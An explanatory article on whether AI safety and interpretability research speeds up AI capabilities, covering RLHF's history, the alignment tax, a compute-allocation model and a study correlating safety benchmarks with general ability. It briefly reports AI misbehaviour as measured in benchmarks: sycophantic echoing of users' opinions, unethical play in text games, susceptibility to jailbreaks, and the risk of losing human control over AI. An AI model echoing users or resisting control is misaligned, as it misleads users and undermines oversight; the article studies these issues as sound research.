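# Does AI safety research speed up AI capabilities? The evidence from interpretability and alignment

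## Safety research, capability research and where they overlap

AI safety research aims to make AI systems trustworthy, and capability research aims to make them able to do more. The two fields share many techniques and often use the same models, so work meant for one can also advance the other. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version together in 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that people who write down a goal for a machine tend to get it slightly wrong, which can lead to dangerous behaviour. But people who could never write a formula for a good backflip can still tell which of two video clips looks more like one. DeepMind's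 announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), likewise introduced the work by referring to the company's technical safety team. The early experiments used Atari games and simulated robots and were far from a commercial product.

In January 2022 OpenAI made the method part of a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team retrained the company's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The new models, InstructGPT, became the default for OpenAI's paying developers. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed later that year, and OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch post that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with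 slight differences in how it collected the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, lists human feedback among the ordinary steps of building a general-purpose model.

The safety teams built on earlier work, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) cited a long line of research on learning from human ratings and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to scale it up. So although the path from a safety team to a commercial chatbot is unusually well documented in this case, it is unclear how much later the chatbot would have come without the safety team.

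### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units (neurons) arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength (weights). Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer changes those lists and passes them on, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers a layer produces for a particular piece of text are its activations. Unlike activations, the weights stay fixed while the model runs.

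Most current models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head selects the relevant earlier tokens and brings over information from them. In "Maria gave her brother the keys because he", one head might connect "he" with "brother". Many heads run in parallel in each layer, and researchers can sometimes work out what a single head does.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, and the network predicts it token by token. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but was trained only to continue text.

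The next stage is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer might use conversations in which people wrote the assistant's replies, or a collection of medical images. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of several answers a person would prefer. Bengio and colleagues group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as "post-training". The public uses the finished system, which combines one or more models with components such as a chat interface, content filters and web access.

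### Same tools, different aims

Safety and capability research are usually distinguished by purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead distinguishes them by what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with whether a system behaves as people intend, has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case. On that view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails on a safety test are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

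Two branches of safety research matter most to whether safety work speeds up capabilities. Alignment training makes a model follow its developers' or users' intentions, and training on human feedback is the standard example. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes by studying its activations, its attention heads, and the concepts picked out by tools such as sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations into recognisable parts). Alignment training deliberately changes the model, whereas interpretability research doesn't have to, so interpretability can affect capabilities only through what people do with its findings.

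Safety and capability research differ more in purpose than in tools. The table below gives one safety use and one capability use for each of five common techniques. A probe, in the third row, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property.

| Technique | A safety use | A capability use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Discourage abusive or made-up answers | Encourage answers that users find more helpful |
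| Fine-tuning | Teach a model to refuse dangerous requests | Teach a model to read medical scans |
| Probes | Look for signs of deception | Estimate whether an answer is right, so that the system can try again |
| Data selection | Keep weapons-related text out of training | Remove duplicates and poor text so that training goes further |
| Evaluation | Find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack | Find out which training recipe gives the better programmer |

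Sometimes the same work serves both safety and capability research. In its discussion of risk assessment, the Singapore Consensus describes a benchmark that grades models on software tasks by how long the tasks take human professionals. The results can serve as a warning to regulators and a target for developers.

Safety and capability research also overlap for a commercial reason, since customers do not want an agent that leaks their files. Bengio and colleagues write that concerns about reliability and security are leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which makes progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that alignment difficulties may also hold back capability development directly, because people cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system to automate research. If that is right, some safety problems are also capability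 problems, and solving them speeds up capabilities whatever the researchers intended.

### Capabilities externalities, differential progress and the alignment tax

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A "capabilities externality" is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term is deliberately neutral, since an externality in economics is any effect, good or bad, that falls outside a transaction. In their account, greater capability has a mixed effect on safety because a more capable model may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage.

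One of their examples is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful because it has more knowledge, because its stated confidence better matches how often it is right, or because it stops asserting things it internally represents as false. More knowledge is a capability gain, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two components, calibration and honesty. They have a similar worry about training on user preferences, since users prefer smarter models. They also give cases in which capability work helps safety. Pretraining, for example, makes models both more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs.

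Differential progress is a gain in safety that exceeds the accompanying gain in capabilities. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of general ability and 40 on a test of safety. Methods A and B both raise the safety score to 50, but A leaves general ability at 60 while B raises it to 70. If ordinary models with a general score of 70 already tend to score 50 on safety, method B has improved safety no more than ordinary progress would have. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report both numbers. Their term "safety-capabilities ratio" is necessarily loose, because the two tests have no common unit and someone has to choose which tests represent "safety" and "general ability".

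In a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited that paper when they applied the idea to choosing AI research projects, and students now learn it from the textbook summary *Safety and General Capabilities*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) addresses the same question for AI systems that do AI research, and warns that these systems may speed up capabilities more than safety because safety is harder to measure.

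The alignment tax is the opposite side effect, a loss of general performance caused by alignment training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) discusses the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, under a heading that mentions "bonuses" as well as taxes. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the drop in their models' scores on some standard language tests. The tax matters in practice, according to OpenAI, because developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at things people value.

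Safety researchers have good reason to push the alignment tax towards zero. If their work goes further and raises performance, the tax becomes negative, which is the same thing as a capabilities externality. People who mainly fear that companies will skip safety measures should be pleased by this result, while people who mainly fear that AI is advancing too fast have reason to be uneasy about it.

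### Three meanings of "performance gain"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "performance". It can mean that the same model scores higher on a test after researchers apply a method to it.

It can also mean reaching the same score with less compute, the calculation that training or running a model requires. Developers can make this saving without raising the best score achieved so far. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This produces a capable model with little compute, but Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher.

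Finally, a gain in performance can mean that people find a product more useful, which shows up in user ratings, subscriptions and revenue. This can happen with no change in what the model knows. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A base model continues text, and on the web a line like that might well appear in a list of similar lines, so the model may respond with more requests of the same kind. After fine-tuning on instructions, it gives five ideas. It may know no more about careers than before, and might get the same mark on a well-designed exam on the subject, but only the fine-tuned version is worth paying for. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that the extra training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2%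 of the compute and data of pretraining.

Test scores depend on the prompt. A base model often does much better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, so the fair baseline (the simpler method that a new method has to beat for its gain to count) is a base model with a good prompt. OpenAI's argument also calls for caution because it dates from 2022, when post-training was a small final step in training. Reinforcement learning can now raise test scores as well as improve a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

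A more useful product may also lead to higher scores later if its revenue pays for larger training runs. A before-and-after test of one model cannot confirm or rule out this effect, because it depends on markets and investment.

### Kinds of evidence

No one can rerun the past decade without safety research and compare the results, so the available evidence is indirect. Each kind of evidence bears on a somewhat different question.

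Estimates by people who did the work or watched it closely come closest to addressing whether safety research speeds up AI progress overall, because they can take into account what others would have done anyway. These estimates rest on judgement, often that of people with a stake in the answer. Correlations between benchmarks depend less on individual judgement. If scores on a safety test rise and fall with general ability across many models, the test probably measures general ability to a large extent, and a researcher who improves the score may only have built a more capable model. The correlation does not show whether safety work caused any model to improve.

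Controlled experiments can establish cause. Researchers apply a method to one model and compare the result with a baseline on the same tasks. This provides the best evidence of how the method affects scores and compute for the models and tasks tested, but the evidence is only as good as the baseline. It provides little information about whether a company would use the method or whether the gain would hold in a much larger model.

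Case histories can trace the influence of ideas, for example by following a finding from an interpretability paper into the design of a later model. A good case history can show that the influence was real, but it cannot easily show that the later model needed the finding. People also remember findings that influenced later models more readily than the many that did not.

AI companies' spending on safety research, their hiring, and the techniques they put into their products are also evidence. Companies know more about their own models than outsiders do, so a method they pay to run at scale is probably useful to them. But they also fund research for reasons of reputation, recruitment or regulation. Most disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, so their silence about a technique is only weak evidence that none of them uses it.

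## Arguments and estimates of how much safety research speeds up progress

Developers choose a language model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and its training method mostly by educated guesswork and trial and error. They know little about how the model produces its answers, and have no particular reason to think its design is close to the best possible with the same chips and data.

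Not understanding how models work internally hinders both safety and performance. To be sure that a model won't deceive its users in untested situations, a developer would need to know how it represents its aims and chooses its actions. An engineer who could follow the model's computation step by step would also see which parts of the network are useful and where an answer goes wrong. Knowledge that helps people steer a network should therefore help them improve its performance, and few deep insights would help with only one.

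### The shared-knowledge argument

Suppose researchers understood AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, well enough to replace its neural network with an equivalent program written by hand. They would be in a strong position to check the program's objective. They would also know how to produce superhuman Go by design, and could start making the program faster or better. Some interpretability researchers think alignment requires understanding language models about this well, enough to write a program as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by hand and without any training.

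On this view, AI research is a single technology tree in which each discovery makes others possible. The same discovery can serve both safety and capabilities, as quantum mechanics served both reactors and bombs. An insight's value for safety and its value for capabilities should rise roughly together, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which insights will favour safety, because a result's uses may take years to appear. A stronger version adds that aiming a powerful system at a chosen goal is harder than building one, so whoever learns to aim it will have learned most of how to build it.

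A more everyday version of the argument is that interpretability helps with debugging. Programmers in computer graphics can inspect an image at each stage, which helps them find faults quickly. People who train neural networks have much less to inspect, so a good interpretability tool would help them whatever their motives. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, has a plan called *intentional design* to watch what a network learns during training and steer it. Its early example is a reduction in hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, which both improves safety and makes a better product.

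If the argument is right, it would not be reassuring to find that interpretability has done little for capabilities so far. The reason may only be that it is still bad at explaining networks, in which case it has done little for safety either. People also disagree about how much it has contributed to capabilities. In a discussion of the forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one contributor wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another offered to bet against this, citing the influence of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, and counts that study as interpretability even where it was informal and ad hoc.

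People disagree partly because they define "interpretability" differently. Engineers look inside networks all the time, so if the term covers all of that work, interpretability has obviously helped capabilities. There are far fewer examples if it covers only the organised research programme, and the one people usually cite first is Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design from 2022.

The weakest step is the claim that interpretability's value for safety and its value for capabilities rise together. A tool that detects when a model outputs a statement it internally represents as false could be very useful to a supervisor without giving an engineer any ideas for a better architecture. Some interpretability methods make performance worse, for instance by forcing a network to pass its information through a small set of human-readable concepts. A method that sorts a trained model's activations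 into concepts gives engineers less to build on than a theory of why transformers store concepts the way they do. Past advances in capabilities have come mostly from high-level ideas and trial and error, so engineers can evidently make a lot of progress without understanding much about how models work. The argument is more convincing for future interpretability methods that work very well than for current ones.

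### Putting numbers on the side effects

Paul Christiano, a lead author of the 2017 work on human feedback, defended that work by arguing that even if every safety insight had some use in capability research, the total effect could still be small. He wrote that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, aren't trying to speed things up, and work in an area where adding more people brings diminishing returns. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 forum post, quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

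As a rough estimate, suppose 10% of AI researchers work on safety, and each advances capabilities 10% as much as someone who works on them directly. Together, the safety researchers then contribute as much to capabilities as 1% of the field would by working on them directly (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01), so progress is about 1% faster. Over ten years, that makes capabilities arrive about five weeks earlier.

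Both inputs are guesses. A stricter definition of safety research might put its share at 1%. Guesses about the effect of each researcher vary far more. Some safety researchers put it at 10% of the effect of direct work, while others seem to assume about 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment research.

| Safety researchers' share of the field | Effect of each, compared with direct work | Speed-up | Ten years of progress arrives sooner by |
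|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 11 months |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10% | 11 months |
| 10% | 1,000% | 100% | 5 years |

A figure of 1,000% means that a safety researcher advances capabilities ten times as much as a capability researcher does. People who find this plausible think that safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the field's original ideas, with training with human feedback as the leading example. Others reply that capability researchers also have many clever ideas, and that the field has tended to overrate clever ideas compared with training bigger models.

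The simple multiplication probably overstates how much researchers of any kind matter, because progress also depends on chips and people duplicate each other's work. If 10% more capability researchers would raise the pace by only 3%, the 1% in the table's second row falls to 0.3%.

A bigger problem is that averages can mislead. If 999 of a thousand safety papers contribute nothing to capabilities and one brings commercial chatbots forward by a year, the average is about nine hours per paper, although no single paper had that effect. So the estimate may be a good guide for a typical project but useless for the rare important one.

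A speed-up also has to be weighed against the benefits of the research. In the second row, the safety field does twelve months of safety research in a year and brings capabilities forward by 1% of a year, or 0.12 months. Suppose losing a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, because governments, companies and the public would also have used that month to prepare. The harm then equals the benefit of 1.2 months of safety research, or 10% of the year's benefit. If safety researchers are only 1% of the field, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

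But if safety researchers make up 10% of the field and each speeds up capabilities as much as someone working on them directly, the harm equals the whole benefit. If each speeds them up ten times as much, the harm is ten times the benefit. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much each safety researcher adds to capabilities, which nobody has measured.

Anyone who accepts the low estimate has a further reason to stop worrying about side effects, because avoiding them would hold back safety research too much to justify delaying capabilities by a few weeks. If a rule against side effects put 30% of safety topics off limits, researchers would crowd into the remaining ones, where extra people add less, and some problems would get no attention.

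### Do small gains compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a different objection, that a small push early on could grow into a large one later because AI progress often looks exponential. The post illustrates this with two curves, one slightly ahead of the other, that reach a dangerous level of capability at noticeably different times.

A critic in the replies pointed out that exponential growth doesn't work like that. Suppose capabilities double every year and a safety paper raises them by 1% overnight. The rest of the field would have needed about five days to make the same gain, so every later milestone arrives about five days early, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. In any model where the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI systems already are, a one-off gain brings later progress forward by the time the field would have taken to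 make that gain.

The time saved by a 1% gain can depend on when it comes, though. If growth is faster than exponential, because better systems shorten each successive doubling, an early gain can save more time than a late one. In a simple model where the pace of progress rises with the square of capability, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date, a 1% gain removes about 1% of the time remaining before that date. That is about five weeks if ten years remain and four days if one year remains.

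The post's defence was that a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now would mean about $12 billion after ten years, if that investment grew at 20% a year. This is a better argument than the graph, because money changes the inputs to later progress. But it applies to impressive demonstrations and successful products, and most safety papers are neither. The critic also asked why the same discovery should be worth as much later as it is now.

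The post is more convincing when it questions whether somebody else would have made a given advance soon anyway. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to the post, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and AI companies then began to train models to use it. If a technique that simple can go unnoticed for years, the person who publicises it may bring progress forward by much more than a few days. Christiano replied, in part, that delay also has a downside, because people who underestimate AI for longer face a more abrupt change later.

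### Separating safety from capabilities by measurement

Hendrycks and Mazeika think experiments can settle much of this if researchers report general ability alongside safety. They suggest tracking general ability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, or by scores in Atari games. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika found methods that improved detection without much change in accuracy.

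They also wrote a checklist of fifteen questions for authors of safety papers. Six of them concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors have to explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and then argue against themselves by naming a way in which it could hasten capabilities or existential risk. The remaining four are boxes to tick:

- Does the work advance tasks that capability researchers already study?
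- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the safety gain come along with, or as a result of, progress in other capabilities?

InstructGPT would clearly get a tick for the second question, though Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. Another question on the list is in effect about the alignment tax, since it asks whether an approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness. Together, these questions favor a fairly narrow set of methods that have almost no effect on performance, positive or negative.

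Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the dangers these models pose. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety work can be done now, and that the rest of the field will build more capable models anyway. They are also sceptical of teams that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives, since a lasting lead over the whole field is hard to achieve.

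Critics object to judging projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has the better ratio, but most people would prefer the second unless a unit of capabilities does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. It makes more sense to subtract the harm from the benefit than to divide one by the other. Defenders of a strict rule reply that researchers are bad judges of their own work, because they have careers and money at stake and can easily persuade themselves that a favourite project is worth its side effects. Requiring everyone to measure capability gains and keep them near zero leaves less room for this.

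People have disagreed more sharply over which safety topics have side effects on capabilities at all. One side says that work on honesty and reliability obviously does, since confident false statements are a major obstacle to selling AI systems. It says interpretability would also be valuable if it explained what models are really doing. The other side says that commercial value is the wrong measure, because a model can become more honest without any gain in its knowledge or problem-solving ability. Training a model to resist adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool it) tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images. This side also says that interpretability research has not made any leading model more accurate.

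The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of gain. Making a model more honest may well make it easier to sell without changing its test scores. Those who count only general capabilities accept this but consider the commercial effect small compared with that of direct capability work. They add that a ban on anything that draws money to AI would be too broad, because it would also rule out public warnings about AI, which draw attention to the field.

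Hendrycks and Mazeika's procedure has a more serious limit for interpretability, because it compares a model before and after someone applies a method. A paper that explains what a set of attention heads does, without changing any model, would score zero on capabilities even if it later gave somebody the idea for a better architecture. The procedure therefore suits training methods much better than explanations.

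### When safety research uses up compute

Safety research may add to AI research, but within a company it also competes for resources, since a chip running a safety experiment can't run a capability experiment at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice, in which one AI company, under a regulator, divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

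In the model, capability rises from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with total compute doubling every six months. The pace of progress depends on how good the current AI is at research and on the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving the share of compute used for capability research therefore cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was and delays the company by 4.1 months.

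Danger here means the risk of permanently losing human control over AI. It comes both from the time a company spends operating models at each level of capability and from each step up to a stronger model, however quickly the company takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The regulator wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without costing customers too much or delaying any milestone by more than a year.

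Extra compute for safety has to come from somewhere. If customers give it up, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If capability research gives it up, capabilities arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also means a longer stay at each dangerous level. Customers lose out in that case too, because better models reach them later. Gan compares the options at a point where safety already receives 14.8% of compute:

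| | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for each percentage point moved | None | 0.11 months |
| Cut in danger for the same amount of compute | Baseline | 25% larger |
| Cut in danger per unit of lost service, if customers can later use the compute that research frees up | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| The same, if they can't | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The last two rows show why the answer depends on what the company can do with its capability-research compute once it reaches the top level of capability and no longer needs it for research. If all that compute can go straight to customers, delay is expensive, and funding the safety work costs less than slowing capability research. If it can't, delay costs little, and slowing capability research is cheaper.

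Several other assumptions can reverse the result. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, the compute for safety research should always come from there, because each percentage point taken causes less delay. Anthropic, an AI company, reported accounts implying that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share may be lower. The result also depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research reduces danger less than taking it from customers, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level and learns little in that time.

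Gan also models safety research that advances capabilities as a side effect, assuming that a unit of safety compute does a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit of capability research. By Gan's formula, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% then makes capability research about 2% faster if the extra compute would have been used to serve customers. If it comes from capability research instead, that research becomes about 8% slower, compared with 10% without the side effect. More safety research can therefore slow capabilities down despite a sizeable side effect, if it uses compute that would have gone to capability research.

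The size of the side effect matters a good deal for planning. Gan imagines a regulator who must set the shares of compute before learning how safety research works. If safety research has no side effect on capabilities, the regulator's ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.3 percentage points over the best informed choice. If it has one, the increase can reach 5.9 points at the main budget, even when freed compute can go to customers. The increase is larger because the side effect brings customers better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could give safety research a larger share.

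The fifth is an assumption, as are most of the inputs. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says the numbers follow from that example's judgements. The model also uses a deadline in place of rival companies, and it assumes the regulator can see exactly what each chip is doing, which is difficult in practice. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety came from best-effort labels for a single week.

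### Customers, recruits and reckless rivals

Safety work can also speed up AI progress by making AI easier to sell, even if it doesn't improve any model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has noted that AI can't be used for some purposes because the law requires decisions to be explainable. Better interpretability could make those uses possible. It is hard to say how much the extra revenue would speed up progress, because investors may already be willing to pay for as many chips as companies can get.

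Safety research can also speed up capabilities through recruitment. Interpretability attracts people who like puzzles and teaches them skills that are useful in capability research. A student who enters the field out of concern about AI may later take a job making models stronger. But interpretability can also draw people away from capability work. This is probably what happens when a professor persuades colleagues in computer vision to try it, even if they then choose the topics with the most commercial promise.

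If its effects are counted as broadly as possible, safety research is partly responsible for the AI companies whose founders and early staff worried about AI risk. But anyone who counts those companies as a harm should count the benefits just as broadly, including that some people had thought about the problem for years before governments took an interest. It also makes sense to separate the side effects of safety research from decisions by safety-minded people to advance capabilities. Some of the people behind GPT-3 cared about safety and expected the model to be a big advance. Their work on it may have sped up AI more than any alignment paper, but it was capability research.

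Another argument is that safety research could make AI more dangerous by slowing down only the cautious companies. Without regulation, safety measures are optional, so cautious companies lose time on tests and retraining while reckless ones carry on. More capable models attract more investment and help to build their successors, so a small lead can grow, and the leading company may be one that ignores safety research. Safety measures do hold cautious companies back. Gan notes that Anthropic has told investors it delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up.

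This argument is nearly the opposite of the usual worry, since it depends on safety measures slowing down the companies that use them. If alignment training makes a product better, a cautious company gains by adopting it and a reckless one has good reason to copy it. The argument applies best to measures that only add delay, such as long testing before release. Rules that bind every company would remove the problem, so people who make this argument usually want more funding for policy work.

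### Publishing and withholding

If safety findings can help capability researchers, safety researchers have to decide what to publish. The debate has centred on interpretability. One argument for publishing is that few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities, so a finding can help interpretability a lot while hardly affecting capabilities. Publishing also brings criticism and new recruits, and interpretability research fits easily into ordinary academic conferences and journals.

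Openness matters even more if progress in interpretability comes from tools. The standard programming libraries for neural networks became good because thousands of people used them, reported problems and fixed them. A secret tool doesn't get that help. Some supporters of publishing accept that good public tools would bring capabilities forward, perhaps by six months over five years, but think this is acceptable if it means that most developers can look inside their models and actually do so.

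Those who favour withholding results reply that the same numbers are a reason not to publish. Most readers of a popular interpretability paper will be capability researchers, and improving a network is generally easier than understanding it. They add that more understandable parts don't guarantee a more understandable system, since people can combine well-understood components into a model that nobody understands. They are also wary of chasing prestige, because the mainstream of the field gives most of it to work that helps to build stronger models. Finally, they argue that if a few publications account for most of the harm, publishing five minor results without trouble teaches a researcher almost nothing about what a major one would do.

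In the most developed version of this case, interpretability researchers can keep publishing for now. On this view, interpretability is among the best kinds of safety research, the field needs to grow, current findings are probably not close to a significant advance in capabilities, and people who want AI research kept private should start with open capability work. But if interpretability ever becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers will probably find serious capability improvements before that point, and they should stop publishing before then. They could instead share results freely within a network of people at different organisations who had promised not to use them to build stronger systems.

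One objection is that researchers at rival companies and universities have no such network for sharing sensitive results. Building enough trust would take years, which is a reason to start early. Another objection is that work too dangerous to publish may be too dangerous to do, since the same people could choose a project with clearer benefits. Secrecy could also put off newcomers and make outsiders suspicious of the field.

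As a compromise, researchers could decide case by case, publishing work with little capability value freely and showing riskier work to a few trusted colleagues first. This is easiest when the danger is specific. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld measurements on graphite because the data would have helped anyone trying to build a nuclear reactor. A vague feeling that a result might be useful to somebody is a much weaker reason to withhold it. Experienced researchers tell beginners not to worry about this, since a first project is unlikely to produce a breakthrough.

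The hard cases are general theories, such as a full explanation of how networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Many interpretability researchers consider this one of the most important open problems in their field and would accept some gain in capabilities to solve it. But if the shared-knowledge argument is right, nobody, including a few trusted colleagues, can foresee the uses of such a theory.

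## Correlations between safety benchmarks and general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting safety and general ability side by side, which tests one method at a time. Researchers can also compare many finished models to see whether the more capable ones do better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). When they do, a developer can raise a safety score just by building a more capable model, then advertise the result as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, is named for this practice.

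The study covered 26 chat models, which are fine-tuned for conversation, and separately analyzed 27 base models. All had openly available weights, and they ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B. It tested each model on twelve benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.

To combine each model's twelve scores into one, the researchers first rescaled every test to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, and used that sum as the capability score. It captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Finally, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and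 the scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are mostly unrelated.

### A worked example

The table applies the method to five invented models, with two tests of general ability instead of twelve. Rank 1 is the lowest. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules.

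| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Jailbreak resistance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 (1) | 30 (1) | 55 (3) |
| B | 30 | 50 | −1.0 (2) | 45 (3) | 80 (5) |
| C | 40 | 70 | 0.5 (3) | 40 (2) | 35 (1) |
| D | 50 | 80 | 1.5 (5) | 70 (5) | 50 (2) |
| E | 60 | 60 | 1.0 (4) | 62 (4) | 60 (4) |

Both ability tests have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model D is 10 points above the average in maths and 20 above it in knowledge, so its standardised scores are 0.71 and 1.41. With two positively correlated tests, principal component analysis always gives each a weight of 0.71 (one divided by the square root of two), so D's capability score is 0.71 × (0.71 + 1.41) = 1.5. With more tests the weights differ, and a test that correlates strongly with the rest gets a larger weight.

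If *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). For truthfulness, only B and C differ in rank, by one each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, the gaps are 2, 3, 2, 3 and 0, so Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer of these models could expect a more capable model to score better on truthfulness, but would need another way to improve jailbreak resistance.

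### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues call any correlation under 0.4 low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. The tests of general ability in their study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The table shows a selection of their results for chat models, scored so that higher always means safer.

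| As capability rises, safety score | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| Rises | ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.82 |
| Rises | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Rises | MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Changes little | Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
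| Changes little | CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Changes little | Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| Falls | MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Falls | Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Falls | WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Correlations with training compute were similar, for example 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.67 for sycophancy. The WMDP result is close to inevitable, because the benchmark gives lower scores for correct answers to dangerous questions, and more capable models answer more of them correctly.

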